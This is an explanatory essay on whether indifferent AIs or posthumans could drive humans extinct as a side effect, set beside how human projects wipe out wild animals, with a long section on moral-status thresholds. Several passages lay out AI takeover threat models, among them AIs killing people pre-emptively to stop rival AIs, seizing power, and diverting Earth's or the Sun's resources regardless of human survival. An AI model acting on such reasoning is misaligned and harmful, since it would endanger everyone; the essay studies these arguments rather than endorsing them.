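# How humans could go extinct because posthumans or AIs do not value human welfare, and the comparison with wild animals

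## The claim that indifference alone could end the human species

Engineers who plan a hydroelectric dam estimate how much power it will generate, what the concrete will cost and how many families will have to move. They do not consider the squirrels in the valley. None of the engineers dislikes squirrels, and the dam would be just as useful if no squirrels lived there, but animals that cannot leave will drown when the reservoir fills.

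Some writers on artificial intelligence and human enhancement argue that humanity could end in much the same way. Beings far more capable than any person now alive would pursue projects that remade the places where humans live, and they would care too little about human welfare to stop. They would not have to hate humans or make war on them. This argument, called the wild-animal analogy, infers how more capable beings would treat humans from how humans treat wild animals. The dam example supports it only partly, because squirrels in other valleys carry on as before. A side effect ends a species only if it reaches every place where the species lives, which for humans is currently one planet.

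Eden (2016) reported in *The Singularity Controversy* that nearly all careful writers on superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, saw the danger in indifference and treated malevolent robots as something from films. The argument has since become much more prominent. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that superintelligent AI will, with high probability, kill everyone if development continues on its current course. In 2025, amid debate over the book, Ryan Greenblatt published Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, but doubts that they would lack such a reason. In 2026 Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disputed a different step of the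 argument. He thinks humans would be unlikely to die passively and incidentally, because they would fight back.

### The beings involved and how they count

A baseline human is a human without radical biological or digital enhancement. This includes everyone alive today, even people with glasses or pacemakers. A posthuman is descended or copied from humans but has basic capacities, such as reasoning, memory or healthy lifespan, that far exceed those of any present human.

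Three kinds of agent could be in the position of the dam builders. Enhanced humans would result from changes to human biology. *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (Rueda 2022) describes how heritable edits to the genome could accumulate until enhanced and unenhanced people could no longer have children together, a common criterion for separate species. Digital copies of human minds, often called uploads, would be made by scanning a brain and running it as software, so each copy would start with the memories and attachments of the person scanned. AI systems are not posthumans, because they are neither descended nor copied from humans, though they learn from what people have written.

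Greenblatt's estimates in the Redwood Research essay leave out any outcome in which digital posthumans hold an appreciable share of power, so they don't apply to a world of uploads. Eden treats artificial and posthuman superintelligence as near opposites. Most accounts he surveys of the first are grim, while most accounts of the second promise an end to disease and ageing. But he warns that either could be lethally indifferent to ordinary humans, so on his view human ancestry does not guarantee safety. Genetic enhancement has also been accused of endangering the species, a charge that Kornienko (2025), in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature*, traces to a 2002 paper by George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi.

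A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Its moral status is how much it counts compared with other beings that have standing. Someone who thinks a squirrel's pain matters a little and a child's matters far more grants the squirrel moral standing but a low moral status. Indifference concerns what an agent does, rather than how much a being ought to count. An AI might accurately represent that humans have moral standing, and even write good essays on the subject, without this affecting any of its choices.

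### What indifference excludes

Indifference means giving a being's welfare no weight, or too little to change a decision, without wishing it harm. By-product extinction is the end of a species as a side effect of projects that did not aim at it. Much of what people fear from more capable beings fits neither definition. Annas, Andrews and Isasi, in a passage quoted in Reason magazine, predicted that posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and fit for "slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might strike first. That prediction combines hostility, exploitation and pre-emptive killing, each of which works differently from by-product extinction.

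A hostile agent wants humans dead or harmed, so it will use resources to reach them wherever they hide. An indifferent agent will not pursue them, so humans could live undisturbed if they found a place that its projects never touched.

An exploiter, by contrast, needs its victims alive. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyses a superintelligence that takes what humans produce, and concludes that self-interest would lead it to leave them enough to remain productive. A patient one would even provide healthcare and education if these raised the amount it could extract over the long run. Indifference becomes relevant when the system is self-sufficient and has no use for human inputs. The paper suggests that even then the system may have some incentive to treat humans well, but it would no longer have the most obvious one, which is that it benefits from what they produce.

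The literature often blurs the line between indifference and exploitation. Eden illustrates indifference with pigs in cramped cages and with the sea mink, which hunters wiped out. In both cases people did not care about the animals' welfare, but they did want something from the animals. His other example, an anthill in the path of a new motorway, fits the claim much better because the road builders want nothing from the ants.

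An agent would kill humans pre-emptively only if it saw them as a serious threat. In his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives this as a second, separate reason to expect an AI to kill people. He argues that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might be a real rival. Even an AI that was mildly fond of humans could have this motive, though the motive would disappear once humans could no longer build anything dangerous. Killing people to seize power in the first place belongs in the same category.

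Researchers disagree about how much of the total danger comes from indifference alone. Greenblatt thinks extinction as a by-product is more likely than extinction from hostility and the fight for power combined. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares under the post, thinks it possible that an AI would care nothing for humans and kill them incidentally for resources, but he ranks this below three other routes: war between powerful AIs, killing by weaker AIs during a takeover, and AIs with particular preferences that conflict with human survival. Much of the risk from AI would therefore remain even if the indifference argument were refuted.

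### Four ways human welfare can fail to count

The dam builders gave the squirrels no weight, so they would have built the same dam in the same place whether the valley held ten squirrels or ten million. Such an agent does not respond to how many victims there are or how much they suffer, and arguing that it could spare them with little effort will not persuade it.

A different agent might give human welfare a little weight. If two sites for a project were equally good, it would choose the one that killed fewer people, but if one site were noticeably better, it would choose that one even if more people died there. Such an agent could be kind in small matters for centuries, and observers could still infer very little from its record about what it would do when more was at stake.

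Humans could also go extinct because an agent gives their welfare full weight but finds that other claims outweigh it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, discusses "super-beneficiaries", digital minds whose individual capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's. Such minds might have stronger moral claims to resources than humans do, since they could turn the same resources into far more welfare. The survey asked about minds with over 1,000 times the human capacity, and some participants doubted that the figure was meaningful. An agent that sacrificed humanity for such beings would have taken every human's welfare into account, so it would not strictly be indifferent. Making it more impartially benevolent would not help humans and might make things worse for them.

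Finally, humans could die out through neglect even if everybody values them. Greenblatt considers AIs that are slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and know it, but never get around to doing it. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely, and observes that people and their organisations are bad at carrying out very small priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main business. Such neglect requires no defect of character, since each of millions of posthumans could sincerely want baseline humans to survive but assume that someone else was responsible for it.

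Only agents that give human welfare no weight or too little weight are strictly indifferent. The other two cases are relevant because the people in the valley drown in those cases too.

### The argument step by step

1. Agents other than baseline humans control the conditions of human life: land, water, air, food, energy and sunlight.
2. Their projects change those conditions so far that humans will die out unless the agents take care to keep them alive.
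3. Keeping humans alive costs the agents something.
4. The agents' concern for humans does not cover that cost.

It follows that baseline humans die out, although nobody set out to kill them.

The premise about concern compares two quantities. Let *c* be the cost of sparing humans, that is, the share of its resources or goals that an agent gives up by leaving humans a place to live. Let *v* be the largest share of its resources that the agent would give up for them, whatever its motive. The agent spares humans only if

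*v* > *c*

Suppose that keeping humans alive takes one millionth of an agent's resources. An agent willing to give up a thousandth would spare them, but if it were willing to give up only a billionth, humans would die even though it prefers that they survive. If keeping them alive took only a trillionth, the agent with the weaker preference would spare them too.

The inequality also applies to an agent that gives human welfare full weight. Let *H* be the welfare that sparing humans preserves, and *T* the welfare that the agent could produce for other beings with all its resources. If welfare rises in proportion to resources, an agent that treats all welfare alike will give up at most the share *H*/*T* of its resources to spare humans, so *v* = *H*/*T*. The more good the agent can do elsewhere, the smaller *v* becomes, even if it values each human as much as before. Humans may still die from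 neglect when *v* exceeds *c*, which is why the formula uses "only if" and not "if".

Defenders and critics of the argument largely accept this comparison and disagree about *v*. Soares argues about an indifferent AI, for which *v* is zero and any positive *c* is therefore too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he argues that a billionaire's ability to give a stranger a trivial sum without noticing the loss gives the stranger no reason to expect the money. Christiano replies that *c* is so small (well under a billionth, by Greenblatt's estimate) that even an AI's faint preference for or against human survival would decide whether it spares them. He sees many ways in which an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Soares concedes in the same exchange that his post does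 not establish that an AI would care nothing about humans, and that the case for expecting everyone to die needs this further step.

Arguments that *v* would be low for AI systems usually rely on the range of possible goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of disagreements about AI risk, found 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, that lead from misaligned superintelligence to the elimination of humanity. In outline, the reasoning is that an AI acquires goals at odds with human welfare and seeks resources and its own preservation to achieve them, and that most possible goals give no weight to humans. The step about possible goals is weaker than it looks because developers do not draw an AI's goals at random from all the possible ones. The argument therefore also needs an account of which goals training tends to produce. For posthumans, it would instead need to explain how they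 lost the human motives they began with.

Levin objects that large numbers of people could die incidentally only if humans lost all power almost instantly, since otherwise they would resist. If he is right, many deaths that look like by-products would be deaths in a conflict. This is not much comfort, because he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between.

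The premise about projects depends on how much the agents want. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those who expect extinction reason that most goals a superintelligence might have would require abundant energy and computing infrastructure, so it would eventually divert resources away from human use. Soares adds that it would not have to touch anyone, because the Earth would freeze if an AI captured the Sun's output. Christiano finds it more plausible that the waste from very rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate first. An agent with modest wants would do none of this, but where several agents hold power, the most expansive one can wreck the human habitat unless the others restrain it.

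### Extinction, dying out and loss of power

Rueda defines a species as extinct when its last member dies, however that happens. Baseline humans might all die within a year because the air had become unbreathable. They might also dwindle over many generations as people chose enhancement or had no children, until the last of them died of old age without anyone killing them. Some people would welcome the second outcome as replacement, the disappearance of humans in favour of successors held to be at least as valuable. Rueda describes a principle that would direct enhancement towards a more valuable posthuman existence, and then raises objections to it. Human extinction could become desirable under this principle, but an extinction that people pursued on purpose would not be a by-product of other aims.

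Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay defines extinction more narrowly, as the death of every human because of an AI takeover and within 300 years of it. People who agreed to become uploads do not count as dead, and it is not extinction if humans make an informed decision to cease, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman, when they could have carried on. If everyone freely chose uploading, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct in Rueda's sense but not in Greenblatt's. The condition that humans could have carried on is particularly important for by-product extinction. Even if its decline is peaceful, a population that stops having children because indifferent agents have taken the land and the food has not chosen to die out.

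Humans might also survive but lose all their power. They would have no say over the planet, the economy or their own future, much like animals in a reserve. Greenblatt expects that even if nobody dies, the future after an AI takeover would be much worse than it could have been. The inequality *v* > *c* doesn't cover that loss because it concerns only survival. Even for survival, *c* depends on what the agent preserves. Keeping Earth intact takes more resources than sheltering living people on a ruined Earth, which in turn takes more than storing and running their minds as software. An agent might be willing to do only the last of these.

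## What happens to wild animals in a human world, and why

Comparisons between humanity's future and the lives of animals go back at least to 1863, when Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper about the evolution of machines. Butler expected machines to overtake people and then keep them roughly as people keep horses and dogs. He thought humans would fare rather well, since owners have good reason to look after useful animals. Later writers used other animals in the comparison and reached much darker conclusions.

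Stephen Hawking used ants for the comparison in his answers to Reddit users, which UPI (2015) reported that October and the Future of Life Institute has reprinted. He told a teacher that the real risk from AI was competence, not malice. Somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project is probably not "an evil ant-hater", he wrote, but will still flood an anthill that is in the way. Like Eden's example of an anthill in the path of a motorway, this is a case of pure indifference.

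In his 2016 book *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls the relationship between people and animals "the best model we have" for how superhumans would relate to humans. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, but recommends it because people can observe how humans treat animals, whereas they can only imagine the alternatives. In an interview carried by MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?*, he described three ways to create superhumans: altering the body by genetic engineering, joining it to machine parts, and building wholly inorganic beings. He expected the upgrades to be so expensive at first that only a small elite would have them, which would turn economic inequality into biological inequality.

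Many of the animals Harari worries about live on farms. A Financial Times review, *Planet of the Apps* (2016), summarised his question as whether computers will treat people tomorrow "as we treat chickens today". He also wanted to change how people treat animals now. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017), he suggests that people have begun to care about lower life forms "perhaps because we are about to become one". A hostile review, Spiked's *Homo Deus* (2016), attributed the whole forecast to his being "an evangelical vegan". That might explain why the comparison appeals to him, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong. A better objection is that chickens are in no danger of extinction. If computers treated people as we treat chickens, people would be confined and slaughtered, but the human species would survive in enormous numbers.

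In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the lineage that became human, and the larger brains of that lineage led to its domination of the world (Campanella, 2024). Nick Bostrom had already observed in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. People have this power over gorillas whether they treat them well or badly. Both gorilla species are critically endangered, but mountain gorillas, a subspecies, have increased to more than a thousand because people guard them.

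### What people want from the animals around them

People exploit farmed animals for meat, milk, eggs and wool. They breed these animals in vast numbers and pay for their food and medicine, and much of the animals' suffering comes from efforts to keep those costs down. A farmed species is unlikely to die out while people want what it produces, but demand can collapse, as it did for working horses.

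People treat pets very differently from wild animals. Owners value their pets as companions and will often pay a large veterinary bill for one animal. They also decide where their pets live and whether they breed. A being that felt about humans as people feel about their dogs would probably keep the human species alive, but it would also control where people lived and whether they had children, which most people would hate.

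People kill pests because they want them gone, not out of indifference. They poison rats and release sterilised insects to wipe out local populations of the same species. From 1888 to 1909, Tasmania's government paid bounties for killing thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for sheep losses. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936.

People do not use most wild animals, keep them as pets or regard them as pests. A family that builds a house on a meadow wants the land. The family neither needs nor dislikes the voles that live there, and will probably never know how many it killed. Wild animals are the relevant comparison for the argument about indifference because most of them stand in this relation to people. That relation can change, however. A fox becomes a pest when it enters a henhouse, and a whale becomes a source of oil and meat once a whaling fleet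 arrives. Figures for "wildlife loss" therefore combine harm from indifference with harm from hunting and pest control, and only part of the loss is evidence about indifference.

### How much wildlife is left

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the standard record of how close species are to extinction. Down To Earth's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction* reports that the December 2026 edition covers 180,090 species, of which the IUCN classes 50,633, or 28%, as threatened (vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered). The threatened share is 41% for amphibians, 26% for mammals, 21% for reptiles and 11% for birds, according to TSN's *Земля наближається до масового вимирання*.

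Far fewer species have disappeared altogether. ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition of the Red List recorded 951 species as extinct, about 0.5% of those assessed by then. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, counts just under 700 vertebrate species lost entirely or surviving only in captivity over 520 years. These are minimum figures, because small invertebrates can vanish before anyone has described them. To correct for this, Robert Cowie and colleagues extrapolated from land snails in 2022 and estimated that between 7.5% and 13% of all known species may have died out since 1500, many times the official count.

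Losses in abundance have been far worse. *Circling the drain* puts the total mass of vertebrates 11,000 years ago at about 300 million tonnes, when there were about 4 million people. By 2015 the total was 1,850 million tonnes, of which domesticated animals made up 76%, humans 23% and wildlife 1%. (The count excludes seals, sea lions, amphibians and birds.) By these figures, the mass of wild vertebrates fell by more than 90%. The starting figure is uncertain, though. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that media and campaign groups repeat such ancient baselines without the researchers' warnings. If wild herbivores were more abundant than the usual estimates assume, as the title suggests, the decline has been even steeper.

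Present-day estimates for mammals are firmer, but researchers still argue about them. An essay on the philosophy site IAI gives an often repeated split of 60% livestock, 36% humans and 4% wild mammals by mass. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated about 20 million tonnes of wild land mammals and 40 million tonnes of marine ones, against 390 million tonnes of humans and 630 million tonnes of livestock. On these figures, wild mammals are nearly 6% of the total, or about 2% excluding marine mammals. Luca Santini and colleagues objected to the method, and their alternative gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that this implied unreasonably large populations, with about 85% of the mass in only ten species. The disagreement matters little here, because even 55 million tonnes would be only about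 5% of the mass of people, livestock and wild land mammals together.

So far, wild species in a human world have usually survived, but in smaller numbers and on less land. Some of these survivors are probably doomed already. When a species' remaining habitat is too small to sustain it but its last individuals have not yet died, ecologists call this an "extinction debt".

### Which losses were side effects

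In 2019 IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, ranked the direct causes of the decline of nature. Changes in land and sea use came first, followed by direct exploitation (mainly hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. A 2022 analysis by Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues in *Science Advances* ranked pollution third but kept the same top two. In the sea, exploitation does more damage than changes in use. Farming accounts for much of the change on land, and livestock alone occupy over a quarter of the world's land, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*.

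Exploitation is the only one of the five causes in which people generally want the animals themselves. Hunters had killed every wild Arabian oryx by the 1970s, and whalers reduced the sei whale to about 15,000 adults. Probably few of them wanted these species to go extinct, since that would have ended the hunting. But they set out to kill the animals, as the hunters of the sea mink did, so these cases are poor evidence about the effects of indifference.

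The clearest side effects come from changes in land use, and one is a real case like the drowned valley. Fräßdorf (2026), in *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, describes *Travunijana tribunicae*, an underground freshwater snail from Bosnia and Herzegovina. A reservoir has covered its known springs since 1967, and nobody has recorded the snail since then. It may survive in groundwater that researchers cannot reach, so the IUCN lists it as possibly extinct. Another snail, *Mercuria maceana*, lived at one site near Barcelona and probably lost it to port and industrial development and construction for the 1992 Olympic Games.

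Other side effects reach animals that live far from any building site. The IUCN moved the emperor penguin to its endangered category because changes in sea ice could halve the population by the 2080s (*Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change*, 2026). The people whose emissions warm Antarctica mostly live on other continents and have no plans to use the penguins' habitat.

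Human projects can harm wild animals even more indirectly through invasive species. Settlers brought cats and foxes to Australia for their own purposes, and the predators spread. They were probably a main reason why the brush-tailed bettong, a small relative of the kangaroo, died out around the 1920s. The settlers did not have to occupy the bettongs' land or even know that the animals existed to cause this harm. According to Fräßdorf, Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since European settlement, with cats and foxes among the primary causes.

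Most causes of decline are therefore side effects, but most recorded extinctions may not be pure cases of indifference, because several causes usually act on the same species. Farmers shot thylacines and also cleared some of their habitat, and Fräßdorf lists deliberate persecution among the lesser causes of the Australian losses. The evidence for extinction through indifference alone is strongest for small animals with small ranges, which few people noticed.

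### How a snail lost its lake

Parreys' thermal snail lived only in Lake Pețea in western Romania, where warm springs kept the water at a temperature it could tolerate. Its shell was at most a couple of centimetres long and had no commercial value. People wanted the hot groundwater beneath the lake and pumped it out, much of it for nearby bathing resorts.

As the pumping continued, the springs weakened and the lake shrank. By 2014 it had dried up almost completely, and by September of that year the last wild snails were gone. People who had seen the danger collected some in 2013 and 2014 and tried to breed them in captivity, but failed, and the last snail died in early June 2016. The IUCN listed the species as extinct in July 2026.

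Nobody had to decide that the snail should die. The resorts' customers wanted a hot bath, and most of them had surely never heard of it. The rescuers cared about the snail, but they had only a few animals in tanks and no control over the pumps. By the time they acted, saving the species meant either restoring the lake or learning to breed an animal whose needs they did not fully understand. Leaving enough water in the ground some years earlier would have made both unnecessary.

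The snail was also vulnerable because it lived in only one place. Many of the molluscs in the 2026 update lived in a single spring, cave or stretch of shore, where one project could affect every individual. Only something that acts over a much larger area, such as climate change, could affect every member of a widespread species.

*Fonscochlea accepta*, a spring snail in Australia's Great Artesian Basin, was also losing water to human wells, but Down To Earth reports that the IUCN moved it from vulnerable to near threatened, a less serious category, after work to cap the boreholes there. People capped boreholes across the basin in large part to save water for farms, so the snail may owe its recovery partly to people acting in their own interest.

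### What people think they owe to wild animals

Few people would say that a wild animal's pain does not matter at all, but their concern is mostly for the species, which gives the individual animal very little protection. Michael Soulé, who helped found conservation biology, insisted in 1985 that conservation and animal welfare were distinct and should remain politically separate. In Australia, for example, the number of numbats, which are small striped marsupials, has risen from about 300 in the late 1970s to between 2,000 and 3,000, partly because Australians kill the foxes and cats that eat them. A fox can suffer as much as a numbat, but it counts for less because foxes are plentiful and because people brought them to Australia.

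The IAI essay questions these priorities. It argues that the value of species diversity is surprisingly hard to explain, and that the most compelling reason to worry about extinction is the harm to individual animals as their species declines. On that view, a million deaths in a common species would be worse than a hundred in a rare one, which is roughly the reverse of how most wildlife law works.

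The law's priorities decided what happened at the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. In 1978 the United States Supreme Court stopped the almost finished dam because it would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. Congress exempted the project the following year, and the reservoir filled. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers and later found more elsewhere, and in 2022 the government took the snail darter off its list of threatened and endangered species. In 2025 researchers including Thomas Near of Yale University concluded that the snail darter had never been a separate species, only an eastern population of the stargazing darter. That finding could have weakened the legal case that held up the dam, although it makes no difference to what any fish in the river could feel.

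Official decisions rarely take account of harm to common wild animals. The European Union's rules on environmental impact assessment require developers to consider biodiversity, with particular attention to protected species and habitats. They do not require an estimate of how many voles a project will kill or how long the voles will take to die. Cost–benefit analysis normally values an effect by what people would pay to obtain or avoid it, so a squirrel's death counts only if someone would pay to prevent it. Officials who are fond of animals could still leave squirrels out of the calculation by following these methods.

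Philosophers have asked whether this treatment is justified. In *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), Clare Palmer compares two events. In 2007, thousands of wildebeest drowned while crossing the Mara River in Kenya, and hardly anyone thought people should have saved them. A few months later, inspectors found starving horses on a farm in Amersham, England, and the public was outraged. A wildebeest can probably suffer about as much as a horse, so capacity for suffering does not explain the different reactions. Palmer argues that people owed the horses care because people had bred them, confined them and made them dependent, which nobody had done to the wildebeest. She calls the common view that wild animals should be left alone the laissez-faire intuition. She defends a limited form of it, in which people may help wild animals but have no duty to help those whose troubles they did nothing to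 cause.

Palmer's view does not excuse the dam builders. She believes that animals, wild or tame, have moral standing and that harming them needs a justification. She also argues that people who destroy a habitat can owe help to the animals they displace. By this standard, people would have a duty to the snails if they pumped the lake dry, but not if a drought dried it up. In practice, people are usually much more lenient, and treat animals that die because of a building project much like animals that die in a storm.

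Writers on wild animal suffering think people owe wild animals more than even Palmer claims. Oscar Horta, one of the best known, starts from how animals reproduce. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her offspring will live to breed. Most of the others die very young, from hunger, cold, disease or predators. Horta argues that if even a small fraction of them can suffer, suffering may well outweigh happiness in nature, and people should intervene wherever they can without making matters worse. Jeff McMahan, Catia Faria and Kyle Johannsen have defended related conclusions. Such interventions have some precedents, such as European countries dropping baits containing rabies vaccine for foxes, though they did it mainly to protect people and domestic animals.

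The usual reply is that people understand ecosystems too poorly to intervene in them. Saving young deer from wolves could simply mean that more deer starve in the spring. Heather Browning and Walter Veit instead argued in 2023 that the number of early deaths is not enough to judge how good or bad the animals' lives were, because even a short life can contain a good deal of pleasure. This disagreement affects what people who care about animals would do. If Horta is right that suffering outweighs pleasure in the wild, then clearing a forest might reduce suffering by preventing many short and painful lives, a possibility some writers in the field take seriously. In that case, full concern for individual animals would not guarantee that their species survived.

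### What conservation has saved, and for whom

People do spend money on wild species. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University's Atkinson Center, estimated that the world spent between 124 and 143 billion dollars on biodiversity in 2019, about 0.15% of its economic output. The report estimated that halting the decline in biodiversity would cost between 722 and 967 billion dollars a year, and that governments were paying 274 to 542 billion dollars a year in subsidies that damage nature.

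These sums give a rough estimate of *v*, the largest share of their resources that people would give up for wild species. They probably understate it because people would pay more than they have so far, but they also overstate it because much of the money buys clean water, fish stocks and tourism, which benefit people. The estimate is clearly between zero and what all threatened species would need.

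Conservation money has achieved a lot. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2021 that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993. Some of the most striking recoveries followed the end of hunting. The Straits Times' *Sei whales rebound, swine fever ravages Indonesian pigs* (2026) reports that sei whales have roughly tripled since the mid-1970s, to about 45,000 adults, though that is still 50% to 70% below the 1956 level. Zoos bred the Arabian oryx after it disappeared from the wild, and 1,200 adults now live free in Saudi Arabia, Oman, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Green turtles are also increasing, according to the IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025).

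The side effects of human projects are harder to stop than hunting, because the projects usually continue. A whaling ban affects one industry, but stopping habitat loss would affect farming, housing, mining and energy. The numbat still occupies only about 0.04% of its original range, and Fräßdorf warns that its gains could quickly disappear if Australians stopped controlling cats and foxes. Of 1,360 bird species that BirdLife International had reassessed by 2025, 61% were declining, up from 44% in 2016, according to Down To Earth.

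A place can be easier to spare before anyone has started work there. Of 201 mollusc species that live only around hot vents on the deep-sea floor, 125 are at risk from planned mining. More than 30 other deep-sea species are not considered threatened, because their known populations live in protected areas where mining is forbidden.

Help also goes disproportionately to animals that people find attractive. Pandas arouse more concern than the blobfish, as the IAI essay notes. In 2025, Benoit Guénard and colleagues examined about 14,600 conservation projects over 25 years, worth nearly $2 billion in total. Vertebrates received 83% of the money, most of it for mammals and birds, while invertebrates, which make up the great majority of animal species, received less than 7%. Only about 6% of threatened species received any support, and 29% of the money went to species in the IUCN's safest category.

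## Ranking beings by mental capacity

The dam builders considered the families in the valley but not the squirrels. Most people would justify this by differences in mental capacity. People reason, make long plans, reflect on their lives and hold one another responsible for their actions, while squirrels do little or none of this. But if these capacities give humans a higher moral status than other animals, a being with much greater capacities might have a higher status than humans. Such beings could give human welfare little weight without being cruel or careless, by applying the rule that humans already apply to squirrels. Ranking beings by mental capacity is the first of several moral assumptions that could lead to this result.

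McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, doubts that humans outrank animals simply because they are human. Most people accept abortion in at least some cases, which suggests that they don't give every living member of the human species the same status. And if species did matter, posthumans different enough to form a new one might outrank humans because of their species.

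But ranking beings by mental capacity conflicts with common beliefs about killing. Some people are born with cognitive limitations so severe that their mental capacities are no higher than a chimpanzee's. Most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody proposes killing such a person to save several others. McMahan thinks no one has reconciled these two beliefs, so the ranking is disputed even for beings that already exist.

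A post-person is a hypothetical being with a higher moral status than a person. The word "posthuman" describes only a being's origins and capacities, so a posthuman would be a post-person only if greater capacities brought higher status. Allen Buchanan cast doubt on that in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), and other philosophers have argued about it since. Nearly all of them have enhanced humans in mind rather than AI systems.

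### Buchanan's threshold

Buchanan follows the Kantian tradition, in which a person is a being with practical rationality. Such a being can act for reasons, hold others to account and answer to them. Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), explains Buchanan's view by contrasting personhood with wealth. Each extra coin makes its owner richer, but someone who already has practical rationality does not become more of a person by reasoning better.

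The resulting principle, which Buchanan calls the moral equality assumption, is that everyone with enough of the relevant traits to be a person has the same moral status. Under this principle, a posthuman who reasoned a hundred times better than anyone alive would be an enhanced person, with the same status as everyone else. Buchanan's main support is that some people already reason far better than others, yet hardly anyone concludes that the better reasoners matter more.

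In *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, Gray (2020) reports that Stan Husi finds the principle lopsided. A being just above the threshold would lose an enormous amount of status if its rationality declined slightly, but gain none if its rationality increased a thousandfold. Husi thinks such an asymmetry needs a very good reason.

Buchanan argued in 2012 that if a being can respond to reasons, others must reason with it instead of manipulating it, may coerce it only under certain conditions, and may hold it responsible for what it does. He could not see how having more of the same capacity would make a comparable difference. His argument explains well why the threshold for personhood matters so much, but it does not rule out some other capacity, one that no human has, that would matter just as much. Buchanan admits that being unable to imagine such a capacity does not make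 it incoherent, but he won't be convinced until someone describes it.

### McMahan's degrees of inviolability

Many people hold that persons are inviolable, meaning nobody may sacrifice them for the greater benefit of others. If that protection were absolute, no being could have a stronger one, and it would be hard to make sense of a higher status.

McMahan replies that hardly anyone believes in absolute protection. Most people would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could prevent the murder of a very large number, and he thinks they are right. He uses torture as an example. The mildest act of torture is barely worse than some act that falls just short of torture. An absolute ban on torture would allow the slightly milder act to prevent a catastrophe, but forbid the slightly worse one even to prevent a far greater catastrophe, which seems arbitrary. McMahan concludes that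 everyone is violable to some degree. Judging by their behaviour, most people regard animals as violable for the sake of a slightly tastier meal, and other people as violable only in extreme circumstances.

He then imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. They would also live longer and be capable of much greater well-being. For the sake of argument, he supposes that people agree on a rough number of lives that could justify killing one innocent person, and he suggests how it might change:

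- Killing one ordinary person could be permissible if it were the only way to save about 1,000 ordinary people from wrongful killing.
- Killing one ordinary person could be permissible to save somewhat fewer supra-persons, perhaps 950 or 900.
- Killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

McMahan chose these figures only to illustrate the idea, but they give humans a great deal of protection. If the rate of 900 held at every scale, killing all roughly eight billion people alive could be justified only if it were the sole means of saving more than seven trillion supra-persons, and not for the sake of a new power station or a faster computer.

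McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right and that having more of our existing capacities would not raise a being's status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged when evolution improved several simpler animal capacities together, and enhancement might likewise produce a new capacity. One candidate he suggests is a strong form of free will, which many people think separates them from animals but which they may not have. Another is the ability to experience someone else's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view.

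McMahan concedes that such speculation proves nothing, but he finds it "too congenial to be true" that the only threshold falls just below all humans, with every possible superior being on our side of it. A convenient belief can be correct, but its convenience is a good reason to check it carefully.

### Strong and weak thresholds

Thomas Douglas drew a distinction that shows what Buchanan and his critics disagree about. Let *k* be a being's level of the relevant mental capacity, *p* the level needed to be a person, and *S*(*k*) the moral status of a being at level *k*.

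- With a strong threshold, *S*(*k*) = *S*(*p*) for every *k* above *p*. No improvement, however large, makes any difference.
- With a weak threshold, *S*(*k*) = *S*(*p*) only up to some higher level *q*. Moderate improvements make no difference, but larger ones may.

The threshold view, on which all beings above a certain level of capacity have equal moral status, is a claim about a strong threshold.

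Agar illustrates weak thresholds with a language school that sorts students of Spanish into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students may differ a good deal in ability and still belong in the same class, but a student who improves enough will move up.

If *q* lies above the most capable human who has ever lived, both kinds of threshold give all existing persons the same status. Buchanan's best evidence, that people treat better and worse reasoners as equals, is then consistent with both. It supports equality among humans but does not show whether beings far outside the human range would have the same status. However, a weak threshold only makes a higher status possible, and Agar needs a further argument to show that there is one.

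### Agar's case for a status nobody can describe

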